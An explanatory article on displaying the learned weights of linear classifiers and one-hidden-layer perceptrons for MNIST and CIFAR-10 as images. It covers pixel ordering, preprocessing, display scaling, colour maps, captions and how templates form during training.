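# Viewing the learned weights of linear and multilayer perceptron image classifiers as images

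## Pixels, weights and scores in the two kinds of classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and assigns it one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture, that there is no obvious way to write a program by hand that recognises a cat, as there is for sorting a list of numbers. Programmers instead collect labelled examples and let a training procedure set the program's internal numbers, most of which are called weights. In the simplest classifiers, these weights come in lists with one entry for each number in the input picture, so each list can be arranged in rows and columns and viewed as an image.

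Linear classifiers and multilayer perceptrons both take an image as one long column of numbers. A linear classifier computes class scores in a single round of multiplying the pixel values by learned weights and adding the results. A multilayer perceptron also uses learned weights, but it computes one or more layers of intermediate values before the scores.

### Images as columns of numbers

MNIST contains small grey images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. In *The MNIST Database*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain how they assembled it from two older sets belonging to NIST, the US standards institute. Census Bureau employees wrote the digits in one set and high-school students wrote those in the other, and no writer appears in both the training and the test images. Each digit fits in a 20 × 20 pixel box, placed within a 28 × 28 image so that the digit's centre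 of mass is in the middle. Most digits therefore have an empty margin around them. Each image has 784 pixels, and each pixel is a whole number from 0 (no ink) to 255 (full ink).

CIFAR-10 is harder than MNIST and holds 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, University of Toronto researchers developed it in 2009 to evaluate generative models, and it then became a common benchmark for classification. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, gives the split as 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, with 6,000 images per class across both sets. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. MNIST's makers removed much of the variation in the digits' size and position, whereas photographs vary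 in viewpoint, lighting and background. Li and colleagues note that all the pixels change when the camera moves.

Turning the grid into a column is called flattening. A University of Washington lesson describes flattening an MNIST image by laying its 28 rows end to end in one line of 784 values. The CIFAR-10 files store each image's 1,024 red values first, row by row, then the green and then the blue. Many people also divide every value by 255 so the inputs run from 0 to 1. The result is the vector x.

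Neither classifier uses the order of the pixels. If someone shuffled the 784 positions the same way for every image, and shuffled the weights to match, every score would stay the same. A person later restores the grid, with its neighbours and edges, to view the weights as an image.

### The linear classifier

A linear classifier computes

s = W x + b

where s is the list of class scores, W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of biases, one constant per class. For CIFAR-10, W has 10 rows and 3,072 columns, x has 3,072 entries, and b and s have 10 each. That makes 30,730 adjustable numbers in all. The MNIST version, with a 10 × 784 matrix, has 7,850. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score.

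Each row of W belongs to one class, and the score of class k uses only that row:

s_k = w_k1 x_1 + w_k2 x_2 + … + w_kD x_D + b_k

Here D is the number of input values. Such a row is a *weight vector*, which contains one weight per input value and is used to compute one score. A brighter pixel raises the score if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative.

Li and colleagues work through a toy case with four pixels and three classes. The pixels are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The cat row of W is 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the cat bias is 1.1, so the cat score is

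0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8

The dog row gives 437.9 and the ship row 60.75 (the slide prints 61.95 for ship, which is the sum before adding the bias), so with these weights the classifier predicts dog. Nearly all of the cat score comes from multiplying one bright pixel by one negative weight, which gives −115.5. A weight's effect on a score depends on the pixel value it multiplies.

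### Softmax and the loss

Raw scores can be any real number. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of the results.

p_k = e^(s_k) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_C))

C is the number of classes. In a second example from Li and colleagues, the correct class (cat) scores 3.2 and two wrong classes score 5.1 and −1.7. The exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and the probabilities are 0.13, 0.87 and nearly 0. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to all three scores would not change them.

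Training needs a single number that measures how badly the classifier is doing, usually the cross-entropy loss. For one image, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct class. For the cat above it is −log 0.13, or 2.04. The loss is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The loss for a whole dataset is the average over its images.

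### Gradient descent and weight decay

Training starts from small random weights, so all ten scores are close to equal, each class gets a probability of about one tenth, and the loss is about log 10, or 2.3. A very different loss at the first step probably means there is a bug.

From there, gradient descent lowers the loss in many small steps. The gradient is the list of slopes that tells how fast the loss would rise if each weight grew a little. Each step moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

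new weight = old weight − η × slope

The number η is the learning rate. Averaging over all 60,000 images for every step would be slow, so practitioners estimate the slope from a small random batch. Maji and Gan (2026) give 32, 64 or 128 images as common batch sizes. Li, Johnson and Yeung (2018) describe the procedure as a loop of sampling a batch, computing the loss, computing the gradients and updating the weights.

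For the linear classifier with softmax and cross-entropy, the slope works out to something very simple. For one training image x, the step changes the row of class k by

−η (p_k − y_k) x

where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. The last factor is the training image itself. In the example with the cat, the cat row gains 0.87η times the image, the row of the wrongly favoured class loses 0.87η times the image, and the third row hardly moves. Without any further penalty, then, each row of a trained W equals its random starting values plus a weighted sum of training images, some with positive and some with negative coefficients.

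Weight decay is the further penalty. Training on the loss alone can fit accidents of the particular training images, which is known as overfitting, and course notes from the Rényi Institute present a penalty on large parameter values as one way to limit it. The usual form adds λ times the sum of all squared weights to the loss, where λ sets the strength. Slides from UBC, the University of British Columbia, add this term to a linear classifier for CIFAR-10, though with a squared-error loss in place of cross-entropy. In gradient descent the slope of λw² is 2λw, so the update becomes

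new weight = (1 − 2ηλ) × old weight − η × slope of the original loss

Every training step first shrinks each weight by a small fixed proportion. A weight keeps its size if the data repeatedly change it in the same direction, and fades towards zero if the data don't change it.

### Adding a hidden layer

The multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer does two rounds of multiplying and adding, with a simple nonlinear function in between:

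h = ReLU(W1 x + b1)

s = W2 h + b2

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. Johnson (2022) writes it as max(0, ·) and uses a CIFAR-10 network with 100 entries in h. Each entry of h is the output of one *hidden unit*, which computes a weighted sum of the pixels using its own weight vector (one row of W1), adds its own bias and applies the ReLU.

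A hidden unit computes its value the same way as a class score, then applies the ReLU. If the three rows in the four-pixel example belonged to hidden units instead of classes, the first unit would output 0 instead of −96.8, and the other two would output 437.9 and 60.75 unchanged. A class score has a fixed meaning because the training labels say which class it stands for, but no label specifies what a hidden unit should respond to. *How Neural Networks See (Part 1)* (Guerzhoy and Zhang, 2018) describes hidden units as features, which are summaries of the data that are useful for computing the outputs. Each hidden unit feeds all ten class scores, through ten separate weights in W2.

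The ReLU is essential. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) put it to their students as a question: what happens to a network without one? Substituting the first line into the second gives

s = W2 (W1 x + b1) + b2 = (W2 W1) x + (W2 b1 + b2)

The product W2 W1 is a single matrix with 10 rows and 3,072 columns, so the network would be a linear classifier with its weights written as two matrices.

Training works as before, with backpropagation using the chain rule to carry the slopes back through W2 to W1. A single training image still adds a multiple of itself to each row of W1, except rows whose hidden unit had zero output for that image. Random starting weights matter more here than in the linear case, because if all the hidden units started out identical, they would always receive identical updates, and the network could compute no more with 100 hidden units than with one.

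Adding a hidden layer improves accuracy considerably. On MNIST, LeCun and colleagues list a test error of 12.0 per cent for a linear classifier and 4.7 per cent for a network with 300 hidden units, both from 1998. A network from 2003 with 800 hidden units and cross-entropy loss reached 1.6 per cent. Some of the later improvement may come from the change of loss as well as from the extra units.

The names can be confusing because sources count layers differently. The MNIST page counts weight matrices, so it lists the linear classifier as a one-layer network and the perceptron with one hidden layer as a two-layer network. The University of Washington lesson counts hidden layers, so it calls that same perceptron a single-layer network.

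### Which weights have the shape of an image

With 100 hidden units, the matrices have these sizes:

| Matrix | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | What one row holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| W (linear classifier) | 10 × 784 | 10 × 3,072 | one weight per input value, for one class |
| W1 (hidden layer) | 100 × 784 | 100 × 3,072 | one weight per input value, for one hidden unit |
| W2 (output layer) | 10 × 100 | 10 × 100 | one weight per hidden unit, for one class |

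Each row of W or W1 has one weight for each value in the image, so the weights can be arranged in the same layout as the image. The result is a *weight image*, which is 28 by 28 for MNIST and 32 by 32 with three colour channels for CIFAR-10. A row of W2 has 100 weights, one for each hidden unit. Arranging them in a 10 by 10 square would be meaningless because hidden units have no positions. For example, swapping units 7 and 52, together with their weights and biases, would change the square without changing any score. The same applies to the weights of further hidden layers, because their inputs are also hidden units. Each bias is a single number, so it can't be shown as an image.

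Code may store the matrix transposed. In the Python library scikit-learn, the first layer's matrix has 784 rows and one column per hidden unit, so each weight image comes from a column.

### Who draws these images, and why

Much of the work of displaying weights as images is done in teaching. In a Toronto machine learning course, Guerzhoy and Zhang trained classifiers to identify which of six actors appeared in a small photograph, first without a hidden layer and then with 300 hidden units, and showed students both sets of weights as images. At the University of Washington, Krishna and Pratt (2024) list visualizing filters (weight vectors, viewed as computations on the pixels) first under "Visualizing what models have learned".

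Weight images can also help reveal problems in training. Scikit-learn's *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST* plots weight images from a network with 40 hidden units. According to the example, weights that look unstructured may belong to units the network never used, and very large weights may mean that the weight penalty was too low or the learning rate too high.

A more ambitious use of the pictures is to work out how a network works. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares weights to the compiled instructions of a computer program, which would have to be reverse-engineered. It notes that papers on vision models quite often show the first layer's weights, because they connect directly to the red, green and blue channels, but that few people look at the weights of any later layer.

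All of these uses assume that the weight images are informative. In one sense they must be, because a linear classifier for MNIST consists of ten weight images and ten biases, and anyone with those numbers could reproduce all its scores. In the 100-unit CIFAR-10 network, W1 holds 307,200 of the 308,310 adjustable numbers, but the image of a hidden unit omits its bias and its ten outgoing weights, so it doesn't show which classes the unit favours. Multiplying by 784 numbers is also very different from looking at them as shades of grey, so the fact that a computer can calculate scores from the weights doesn't establish how much of a classifier a person can read from the images.

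## Turning a weight vector into an image: pixel order, scale and colour

Drawing a weight vector takes only a few lines of code, but most of them involve a choice. The programmer has to select the right weights from the matrix, arrange them in pixel order, account for any preprocessing of the pixels before training, and decide which weight gets which shade. A wrong choice rarely causes an error message and still produces an image, so a viewer who expects weight images to look odd may blame the classifier for a mistake in the plotting code.

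### Taking the right numbers from the matrix

Scikit-learn stores the weight vectors of its linear classifiers as rows and those of its multilayer perceptron as columns. Its example *MNIST classification using multinomial logistic + L1* fits a softmax classifier to the digits and reshapes row i to draw the *template*, or weight image, of digit i.

Mixing up rows and columns is usually obvious at once, because a row of a 784 × 40 matrix has 40 entries and can't fill a 28 × 28 grid. But with 784 hidden units, a row also fits the grid. That row holds the weights from one pixel to all 784 units, and because the units are numbered arbitrarily, its image looks like noise however good the network is.

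Reshaping the whole matrix at once carries a similar risk if the dimensions are in the wrong order. In the *Multiclass Support Vector Machine exercise* from CS231n, Stanford's computer vision course, students train a linear classifier on CIFAR-10. Its weight matrix has 3,073 rows and ten columns, one per class. The last row holds the biases, which the course treats as weights on an extra input that always equals 1. The plotting code drops this row because it belongs to no pixel, then reshapes the remaining 30,720 numbers to 32 × 32 × 3 × 10, with the classes last. Reshaping to 10 × 32 × 32 × 3 would also run without an error, since the reshape function checks only the total count, but the first "class" would then mix all ten classes' weights on roughly the first 307 inputs.

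### Putting the weights back in pixel order

Deep Learning Tutorials states that the programmer has to reshape the weights in the same order the images were flattened to restore the grid. If the rows of an MNIST image were laid end to end, the pixel in row r and column c (counting both from zero) became number 28r + c, so weight number 28r + c goes back to that position.

Some software flattens images column by column instead. Reading such a vector row by row reflects the picture across its diagonal. This is obvious in a digit but easy to miss in a weight image with no clear top or bottom.

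Colour images allow a worse mistake, because two orders are in common use. The CIFAR-10 files store one whole colour after another (plane by plane), while plotting software usually expects the colours pixel by pixel, with the red, green and blue values of the first pixel followed by those of the second. If k is 0 for red, 1 for green and 2 for blue, the two orders put the same value at different positions:

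plane by plane: 1,024k + 32r + c

pixel by pixel: 96r + 3c + k

An image of 2 by 2 pixels, with 12 numbers, is enough to show the effect of confusing them. Suppose all four pixels should appear pure red, so each has a red value of 1 and green and blue values of 0. Plane by plane, the list is

1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0

and pixel by pixel it is

1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0

Code written for pixel-by-pixel order splits the first list into groups of three. The top left pixel gets 1, 1, 1, which is white, and the next gets 1, 0, 0. The table lists all four pixels for both mistakes.

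| Order of the list | Order the code assumes | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| either | the same | red | red | red | red |
| plane by plane | pixel by pixel | white | red | black | black |
| pixel by pixel | plane by plane | red | blue | green | red |

At full size, reading plane-by-plane weights in pixel-by-pixel order produces a recognisable three-by-three grid of shrunken copies of the image. The grid appears because each row of the display uses 96 numbers, which is three rows of a single colour plane. The top three copies come from the red weights, the middle three from the green and the bottom three from the blue. If the weights vary smoothly, the copies are nearly grey, because the three numbers that set each displayed pixel's colour come from neighbouring pixels of one plane. The copies would be much harder to spot in a noisy weight image.

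To avoid this, someone who trained on the rows of the CIFAR-10 files can reshape each weight vector to 3 × 32 × 32 and then move the colour axis to the end. The CS231n notebook doesn't need this step when plotting, because its images already have the shape 32 × 32 × 3 before it flattens them. Before training, the notebook also averages the flattened training images, reshapes the result to 32 × 32 × 3 and displays it, which can serve as a check. If this average or a single training image displays correctly, the same reshaping will put the weights in the right places.

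The colour channels can also be in the wrong order. An example notebook for Caffe, a deep-learning library, loads a network that takes its colours as blue, green, red, and swaps the channels of the input photograph to match. When it draws the first layer's weights, it moves the colour axis to the end but doesn't swap the channels back, so the picture shows weights on blue as red and weights on red as blue. A filter that responds more strongly to orange than to blue would appear to do the opposite.

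### Allowing for preprocessing

A weight multiplies the classifier's input, which may not be the original pixel value. If preprocessing divides every pixel by 255, the weight on original pixel j is w_j / 255. Every weight is scaled by the same factor, so only the numbers on the image's colour scale change.

Standardising the pixels has a larger effect. It subtracts from each pixel its own mean μ_j over the training images and divides by its own standard deviation σ_j. Expanding the score shows the weights on the original pixels:

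Σ w_j (x_j − μ_j) / σ_j + b = Σ (w_j / σ_j) x_j + (b − Σ w_j μ_j / σ_j)

If the pixels were standardised before training, the weight on raw pixel j is w_j / σ_j, where w_j is the learned weight and σ_j is the pixel's standard deviation. A pixel in the middle of the digit might have a standard deviation of 100, and one near the edge, where ink is rare, a standard deviation of 2. If both have a learned weight of 0.1, their weights on the raw pixels are 0.001 and 0.05. The two pixels look the same in an image of the standardised weights, but the edge pixel's weight is fifty times larger in an image of the raw weights. A pixel that never changes has a standard deviation of zero, so the division is undefined and the pixel has to be handled separately, for example by drawing it in the colour of a zero weight.

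scikit-learn's L1 example standardises the digits and draws the weights as they are, so its images show the effect of moving each pixel by one standard deviation. An image of w_j / σ_j would show the effect of moving each pixel by one grey level. Both are legitimate, though the standardised version is probably easier to look at, since pixels that rarely contain ink can't dominate it merely because they vary so little.

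Subtracting the mean without dividing leaves every weight alone:

w · (x − μ) + b = w · x + (b − w · μ)

Converting a classifier from mean-subtracted pixels to the original pixel values changes only the bias, which isn't in the image. The *Multiclass Support Vector Machine exercise* subtracts the mean from its photographs, so its weight images already show the weights on the original pixel values. Subtracting the mean can still affect which weights the classifier learns, because each training step then adds multiples of centred images instead of the originals.

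Whitening changes the image much more. It multiplies the centred pixels by a matrix T that makes them uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. *Exercise:Convolution and Pooling*, from a Stanford tutorial on feature learning, shows that if the network computes W T(x − μ) + b, the weights on the raw pixels are the rows of WT, and the bias becomes b − WTμ. McCormick (2014), in his notes on the exercise, points out that this requires multiplying by T only once, on the weight matrix, instead of on every patch of every image.

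The usual choice for images is ZCA whitening, for which T = U diag(1/√(λ_i + ε)) Uᵀ. The columns of U are the directions of variation in the training images, λ_i is the variance along direction i, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by numbers close to zero. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.9 and ε is zero. Then T has 1.94 on its diagonal and −1.22 off it, and the weights (1, 0) on the whitened pixels become (1.94, −1.22) on the raw ones. The single nonzero pixel in the image of the whitened weights becomes a contrast between two pixels in the image of the raw weights. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so converting to raw weights tends to bring out fine detail.

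ZCA-whitened images still look like images, so a programmer can reshape either w or WT. PCA whitening leaves out the final U and gives each image as a list of amounts along the directions of variation. These amounts don't correspond to pixel positions, so a weight vector for them must be multiplied by T to become an image. Zhu notes in a Stanford student report that the ZCA matrix is symmetric and the PCA matrix isn't. Using T in place of its transpose therefore ruins the image with PCA but makes no difference with ZCA. Both conversions require the original T. The exercise code reproduced in *Deep learning:二十二(linear decoder练习)* saves the whitening matrix and the mean with the learned features, partly because a later exercise must repeat the same preprocessing.

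### Choosing the range

Screens can't display a negative amount of light, so the programmer has to map the weights to values from 0 to 1 (or 0 to 255). Nearly all plotting code uses the same formula:

d = (w − lo) / (hi − lo)

A weight equal to lo becomes 0, which is black on a grey scale, and a weight equal to hi becomes 1, which is white. The rules differ in how they set lo and hi.

| Rule | lo | hi | Where a zero weight falls |
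|---|---|---|---|
| Per-image scaling | smallest weight in this image | largest weight in this image | at a different shade in each image |
| Common scaling | smallest weight in all the images shown | largest weight in all the images shown | at one shade for all images, rarely the middle |
| Zero-centred scaling | −m | m | exactly in the middle |

Here m is usually the largest absolute weight, either in one image or across all of them. Using the maximum across all images lets them share a zero-centred range.

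Suppose image A has four weights, (−0.02, 0, 0.01, 0.02), and image B has weights twenty times as large, (−0.4, 0, 0.2, 0.4). Per-image scaling from 0 to 255 gives both images the same pixel values, 0, 128, 191 and 255. Common scaling, which maps −0.4 to 0 and 0.4 to 255 in both images, leaves B unchanged but turns A into 121, 128, 131 and 134, which most people would see as uniform grey.

Per-image scaling makes the pattern in each weight vector visible, however weak it is. It also gives noise the same contrast as a strong pattern, and a vector with small weights may contain only random starting values that training never changed. Common scaling shows differences in size but hides the pattern in a vector with small weights. Comparing sizes makes sense for the ten classes of a linear classifier because their scores go into the same softmax, but for hidden units the outgoing weights matter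 as well.

The shade given to zero can mislead viewers even in a single image. Let C = (−0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.3). Scaling from the minimum to the maximum gives grey levels of 0, 64, 128 and 255. The zero weight appears dark grey, as if it were negative, and the positive weight 0.1 appears in the middle grey that many viewers would take for zero. Zero-centred scaling uses the range −0.3 to 0.3 and gives 85, 128, 170 and 255. This puts zero at middle grey but reduces contrast, because no weight uses the shades below 85. If every weight in an image is positive, minimum-to-maximum scaling draws the smallest one as black.

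The corners of an MNIST template can show which shade represents zero. The corner pixels contain no ink in the training images, so the data never change their weights. With weight decay and enough training, these weights shrink towards zero, so the corners have a shade close to that of zero, whatever rule the programmer chose for assigning shades. Without weight decay, the corners show the random starting values.

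Large outliers are another common problem. Suppose one weight in an MNIST image is 5 and the other 783 lie between −0.1 and 0.1. With the range −5 to 5, those 783 weights all get grey levels between 125 and 130, and the picture is a grey square with one white dot. The programmer can clip the weights to a narrower range, such as −0.1 to 0.1, and draw everything outside it in the end colours. Clipping restores the contrast among the small weights, but a weight of 5 then looks the same as a weight of 0.1. Choosing the limits by percentile, for instance so that 1 per cent of the weights fall outside, keeps one outlier from setting the range.

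### The rules in published code

Widely copied examples use quite different scaling rules. sklearn-theano's *Visualization of first layer filters* and the Caffe notebook draw the first layers of convolutional networks. These networks apply small filters at every position of a photograph, but the scaling problem is the same as for whole-image weights.

| Example | Source of the range | Zero weight | Colours |
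|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, perceptron | all hidden units, with both limits halved | same grey in every image | grey |
| scikit-learn, L1 | largest absolute weight in all ten classes | white | red, white, blue |
| *Multiclass Support Vector Machine exercise* | all classes and all colour channels | same grey in every image | full colour |
| sklearn-theano | each colour channel of each filter | varies, often tinted | full colour |
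| Caffe | everything passed to the plotting function | same grey in every image | full colour |

The perceptron example from scikit-learn sets its display range by halving the smallest and largest weights in the whole first layer. With weights from −0.8 to 0.6, the display would run from −0.4 to 0.3, and weights of −0.5 and −0.8 would both be black. Halving both limits increases the contrast without changing the shade of zero, here 146 out of 255, somewhat lighter than the middle. The comment in the code explains only that the weights share a scale, so a reader who skips the plotting line won't know that it clips the extremes. The range also comes from all 40 hidden units, while the figure shows only 16, so a unit left out of the figure can determine the contrast of the ones shown. The University of Washington's *Neural Networks* lesson copies the halved range, commenting that it improves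 the display, and shows all 40 units.

CS231n scales its ten CIFAR-10 templates together, using one minimum and one maximum for all classes and colours. The code computes the display values because the plotting library, Matplotlib, applies its range and colour map settings only to arrays with one number per pixel. When given three decimal numbers per pixel, Matplotlib treats them as amounts of red, green and blue light and clips them to the range 0 to 1. Without scaling, negative weights would therefore become 0 and small positive weights would look almost black. The course's *Softmax exercise* uses the same plotting code for a classifier trained with cross-entropy, but takes the minimum and maximum from that classifier's own weights.

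Per-image scaling can also be applied to each colour channel separately. The code from sklearn-theano does this by taking a filter's minimum and maximum over height and width only. A filter might have red weights of −1 and 1 at two positions, and green and blue weights of −0.01 and 0.01 at the same positions. It would respond almost entirely to red, but separate scaling would give the first position the display values 0, 0, 0 and the second 255, 255, 255, so the filter would look black and white. A single range for all three channels would give dark cyan and light red. Separate ranges can also put zero at a different level in each channel, tinting regions where all three weights are zero.

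Caffe's plotting function, vis_square, subtracts an array's smallest value and then divides by the largest remaining value. The notebook passes it all 96 first-layer filters together, which gives common scaling. Calling it once for each filter would give per-image scaling. The function also changes the array in place. If the array shares memory with the network, as Caffe's Python arrays normally do, drawing the weights overwrites them, and any photograph classified later in the session would go through altered filters. The notebook's own results are unaffected because it classifies its photograph before drawing anything. Copying the weights before plotting avoids the problem.

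In other libraries, one argument can determine the scaling. PyTorch has a function that arranges images in a grid, with an option to normalise them that is off by default (PyTorch's *torchvision.utils*). With normalisation on, the function uses the minimum and maximum of the whole set, which is common scaling, unless the scale_each option is also on. A programmer can also set the limits by hand, using the argument named value_range in the newer documentation (PyTorch's *make_grid*). Passing −m and m gives zero-centred scaling.

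### Grey, diverging and full colour

A grey map gets steadily lighter from the lowest weight to the highest. It shows shapes well and stays readable in black-and-white print, but a viewer can't tell a positive weight from a negative one without knowing which grey stands for zero. Matplotlib's default map, which the University of Washington lesson uses, has the same limitation. It runs from dark purple through green to yellow, and the colour of a zero weight depends on where zero falls in the range.

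A diverging colour map has a different colour at each end and a neutral colour in the middle. If the range is centred on zero, the hue shows a weight's sign and the intensity shows its size. This works particularly well in scikit-learn's L1 example, which penalises the absolute values of the weights and ends with about 80 per cent of them exactly zero. Those weights appear white, so the rest stand out. The example uses the RdBu map, which runs from red at the low end to blue at the high end, so negative weights are red. Viewers used to heat maps where red means high may well read the signs the wrong way round.

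A diverging colour map needs a range centred on zero. If image C from the earlier example used RdBu with a range from its minimum to its maximum, the zero weight would appear pinkish orange and the positive weight 0.1 would appear white. A viewer would have more reason to trust these wrong signs than the ambiguous greys, because white normally means zero in a diverging map.

MNIST stores ink as high values, so a grey colour map that runs from black to white draws white digits on black, but many figures reverse this to look like ink on paper. If a figure shows the digits in black on white but positive weights in white, a white stroke in a weight image marks a place where black ink raises the score. Using the same shade for high values in both kinds of image prevents this confusion.

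The advice in *Visualizing Weights* for the first layer of a convolutional network is to show the weights as they are. The result can look like a blurry photograph, but its colours have a different meaning. In a zero-centred image, a pixel with three zero weights appears mid-grey, and every colour is a departure from that grey. Some examples, with weights given as fractions of m:

| Red, green and blue weights | Display values from 0 to 1 | What appears |
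|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | mid-grey |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | light red |
| −1, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | dark cyan |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1, 1 | light cyan |
| −1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0 | black |

A negative weight on red appears as cyan because it reduces the red light and leaves the green and blue unchanged. Positive weights on green and blue also appear as cyan, but lighter. With weights of −1, 0, 0 on red, green and blue, a bright cyan pixel in the photograph leaves the score unchanged and a red one lowers it, whereas with 0, 1, 1, the cyan pixel raises the score and the red one has no effect. Black means that light of any colour at that place lowers the score.

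A blue patch in a weight image doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier separates blue from other colours. If the red, green and blue weights are 0, 0 and 1, a blue pixel and a white pixel contribute the same amount, since both have a full blue value. To favour blue over white, the classifier also needs a negative weight on red or green.

The red, green and blue weights can be shown as three separate images, each with the same zero-centred diverging colour map, to avoid confusing the display's colours with the signs of the weights. These images take up three times the space, and the viewer has to combine them. A single image of the sum of the three weights at each pixel, also with a diverging map, is more compact. It shows how the score changes when a pixel gets brighter by the same amount in all three channels, but not how the score depends on colour.

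A 28 by 28 image is tiny on a modern screen, so software enlarges it. Some enlargement methods blend neighbouring pixels, which makes noisy weights look smoother than they are. All the examples in the table above except the perceptron one explicitly choose the nearest-pixel setting, which draws each weight as a plain square.

### What the caption must state

None of the weight figures these examples produce has a colour bar, so a viewer can't tell the size of any weight from the picture alone, and in most of them can't tell which colour represents zero. A caption can supply this information. It should also identify the class or hidden unit in each image and, if the figure shows only some of the units, explain how the programmer chose them. It should describe the preprocessing and state whether the weights apply to the processed or the original pixels.

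A figure caption should give the weight values at the two ends of the display range. These limits are more useful than the name of the scaling rule, because "normalised weights" could describe almost every method in this section. Readers can use them to work out where zero lies and to compare figures. If each image has its own range, the caption should give the limits for each, or at least note that brightness isn't comparable between images. It should also note any clipping and identify the colour used for positive weights. For full-colour images, it should include the channel order and the colour of a pixel whose three weights are all zero.

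For an imaginary linear classifier on MNIST, a sufficient caption would be:

*Weights for the ten digit scores, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and not centred. All ten images use the range −0.6 to 0.6. Blue is positive, white is zero and red is negative. The 0.4 per cent of weights outside the range appear in the end colours.*

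## What the template of a linear classifier shows

Teachers often explain a linear classifier as template matching. The classifier has one image per class, compares each with the input, and chooses the class whose image fits best. *Linear Classification*, a set of notes for Stanford's CS231n course, likens this to a nearest-neighbour method, which labels a picture by finding the most similar training image, but a linear classifier keeps one learned image per class instead of thousands of training images. The comparison is fair, but the classifier measures fit with a dot product, which differs in several ways from what people mean by resemblance.

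### What counts as a match

The weighted sum of pixel values in a class score is the dot product w · x, which also has a geometric form:

w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), ‖x‖ is the length of the input, and θ is the angle between them. The cosine has its maximum, 1, when the two vectors point in the same direction. The input of length 1 with the highest score is therefore w / ‖w‖, the template rescaled to length 1.

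Most templates contain negative numbers, so they aren't possible photographs. If pixel values can't go below zero, the highest-scoring input of a given length is the template with its negative weights set to zero and the rest rescaled. If the length can vary and pixel values range from 0 to 1, the highest-scoring input is white wherever the weight is positive and black wherever it is negative. Weights of 0.001 and 0.5 then both produce a white pixel, so this image can look quite different from the weight image.

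The dot product w · x depends on the lengths of w and x as well as the angle between them. Doubling every pixel value doubles w · x, although the picture shows the same thing. Harvey Mudd College's *Softmax Regression for Multiclass Classification* interprets the weight vectors as the directions of the classes, with a smaller angle giving a larger dot product. This is reliable only if the weight vectors are equally long. For example, with the input (1, 1) and no biases, a class with weights (1, 1) scores 2 and loses to a class with weights (3, 0), which scores 3, even though the first weight vector points in exactly the same direction as the input.

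A simpler way to use one image per class is to average the training images of each class and choose the class whose average is closest to the input. This turns out to be a linear classifier too. If m_k is the average image of class k, the squared distance is

‖x − m_k‖² = ‖x‖² − 2 m_k · x + ‖m_k‖²

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every class, so the closest average image m_k is the one that maximizes m_k · x − ½‖m_k‖². This score is linear in x, with m_k as the template and −½‖m_k‖² as the bias.

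On CIFAR-10, UBC reports an accuracy of 27 per cent for using the class averages as templates and 35 per cent for a linear classifier trained with a squared-error loss. Guessing would get 10 per cent. Both classifiers have ten templates and compute scores the same way, so the eight-point improvement comes from better weights than the class averages.

### How training images add up to a template

With cross-entropy loss, a single training image adds a multiple of itself to every template. The University of Edinburgh's *Softmax regression* derives the gradient for a batch of examples, which sums these multiples. With N images and the loss averaged over them, the step is

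change in w_k = (η / N) Σ_i (y_ik − p_ik) x_i

Here y_ik is the label (1 or 0) of class k for training image x_i, and p_ik is the current probability of that class. A positive coefficient adds the image to the template, and a negative one subtracts it.

Suppose all weights and biases start at zero. Every class then gets a probability of 0.1, so the coefficient is 0.9 for the images of class k and −0.1 for all the others. If the ten classes are equally large, as in CIFAR-10, the images of class k make up a tenth of the training set and contribute m_k / 10. Subtracting a tenth of every image contributes −m / 10, where m is the average of the whole training set. The first step is therefore

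change in w_k = (η / 10) (m_k − m)

After one step, the template is proportional to the class average minus the overall average. This is exact when the classes are equal in size and nearly true for MNIST, whose classes are roughly equal. If a pixel in the centre has an average ink value of 0.1 in zeros and 0.5 over all digits, its weight in the template of 0 becomes −0.04η. A pixel on the ring of the zero, with averages of 0.6 and 0.3, gets a weight of 0.03η. The template therefore shows a light ring around a dark centre. A pixel whose average ink is the same in zeros as in all digits has zero weight, however high that average is. Starting from small random weights or using a small batch adds noise to the template.

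At this point, the classifier picks the class with the largest m_k · x, because the term m · x is the same for all ten classes. The biases haven't changed, because the coefficients for each class add up to zero. The scores therefore lack the correction −½‖m_k‖² of the nearest-average method, and the classifier picks classes with bright average images too often.

Later steps use different coefficients because the probabilities have changed. The table gives four possible states for one image of a 4, with made-up probabilities.

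| State of the image | Probability of 4 | Probability of 9 | Coefficient in the template of 4 | Coefficient in the template of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.10 | +0.90 | −0.10 |
| Clearly correct | 0.99 | 0.005 | +0.01 | −0.005 |
| Uncertain | 0.50 | 0.45 | +0.50 | −0.45 |
| Wrong | 0.10 | 0.85 | +0.90 | −0.85 |

An easy 4 soon has almost no influence on further training steps. Those steps continue to add a 4 that resembles a 9 to the template for 4 and subtract it from the template for 9, and they do the reverse with a 9 that resembles a 4. The strokes that the two groups share largely cancel, leaving the places where they differ, such as the top, which is closed in a 9 and often open in a 4. Weights grow there even if those pixels don't stand out in the average 4, so the template moves away from the average image and towards the details that separate similar digits.

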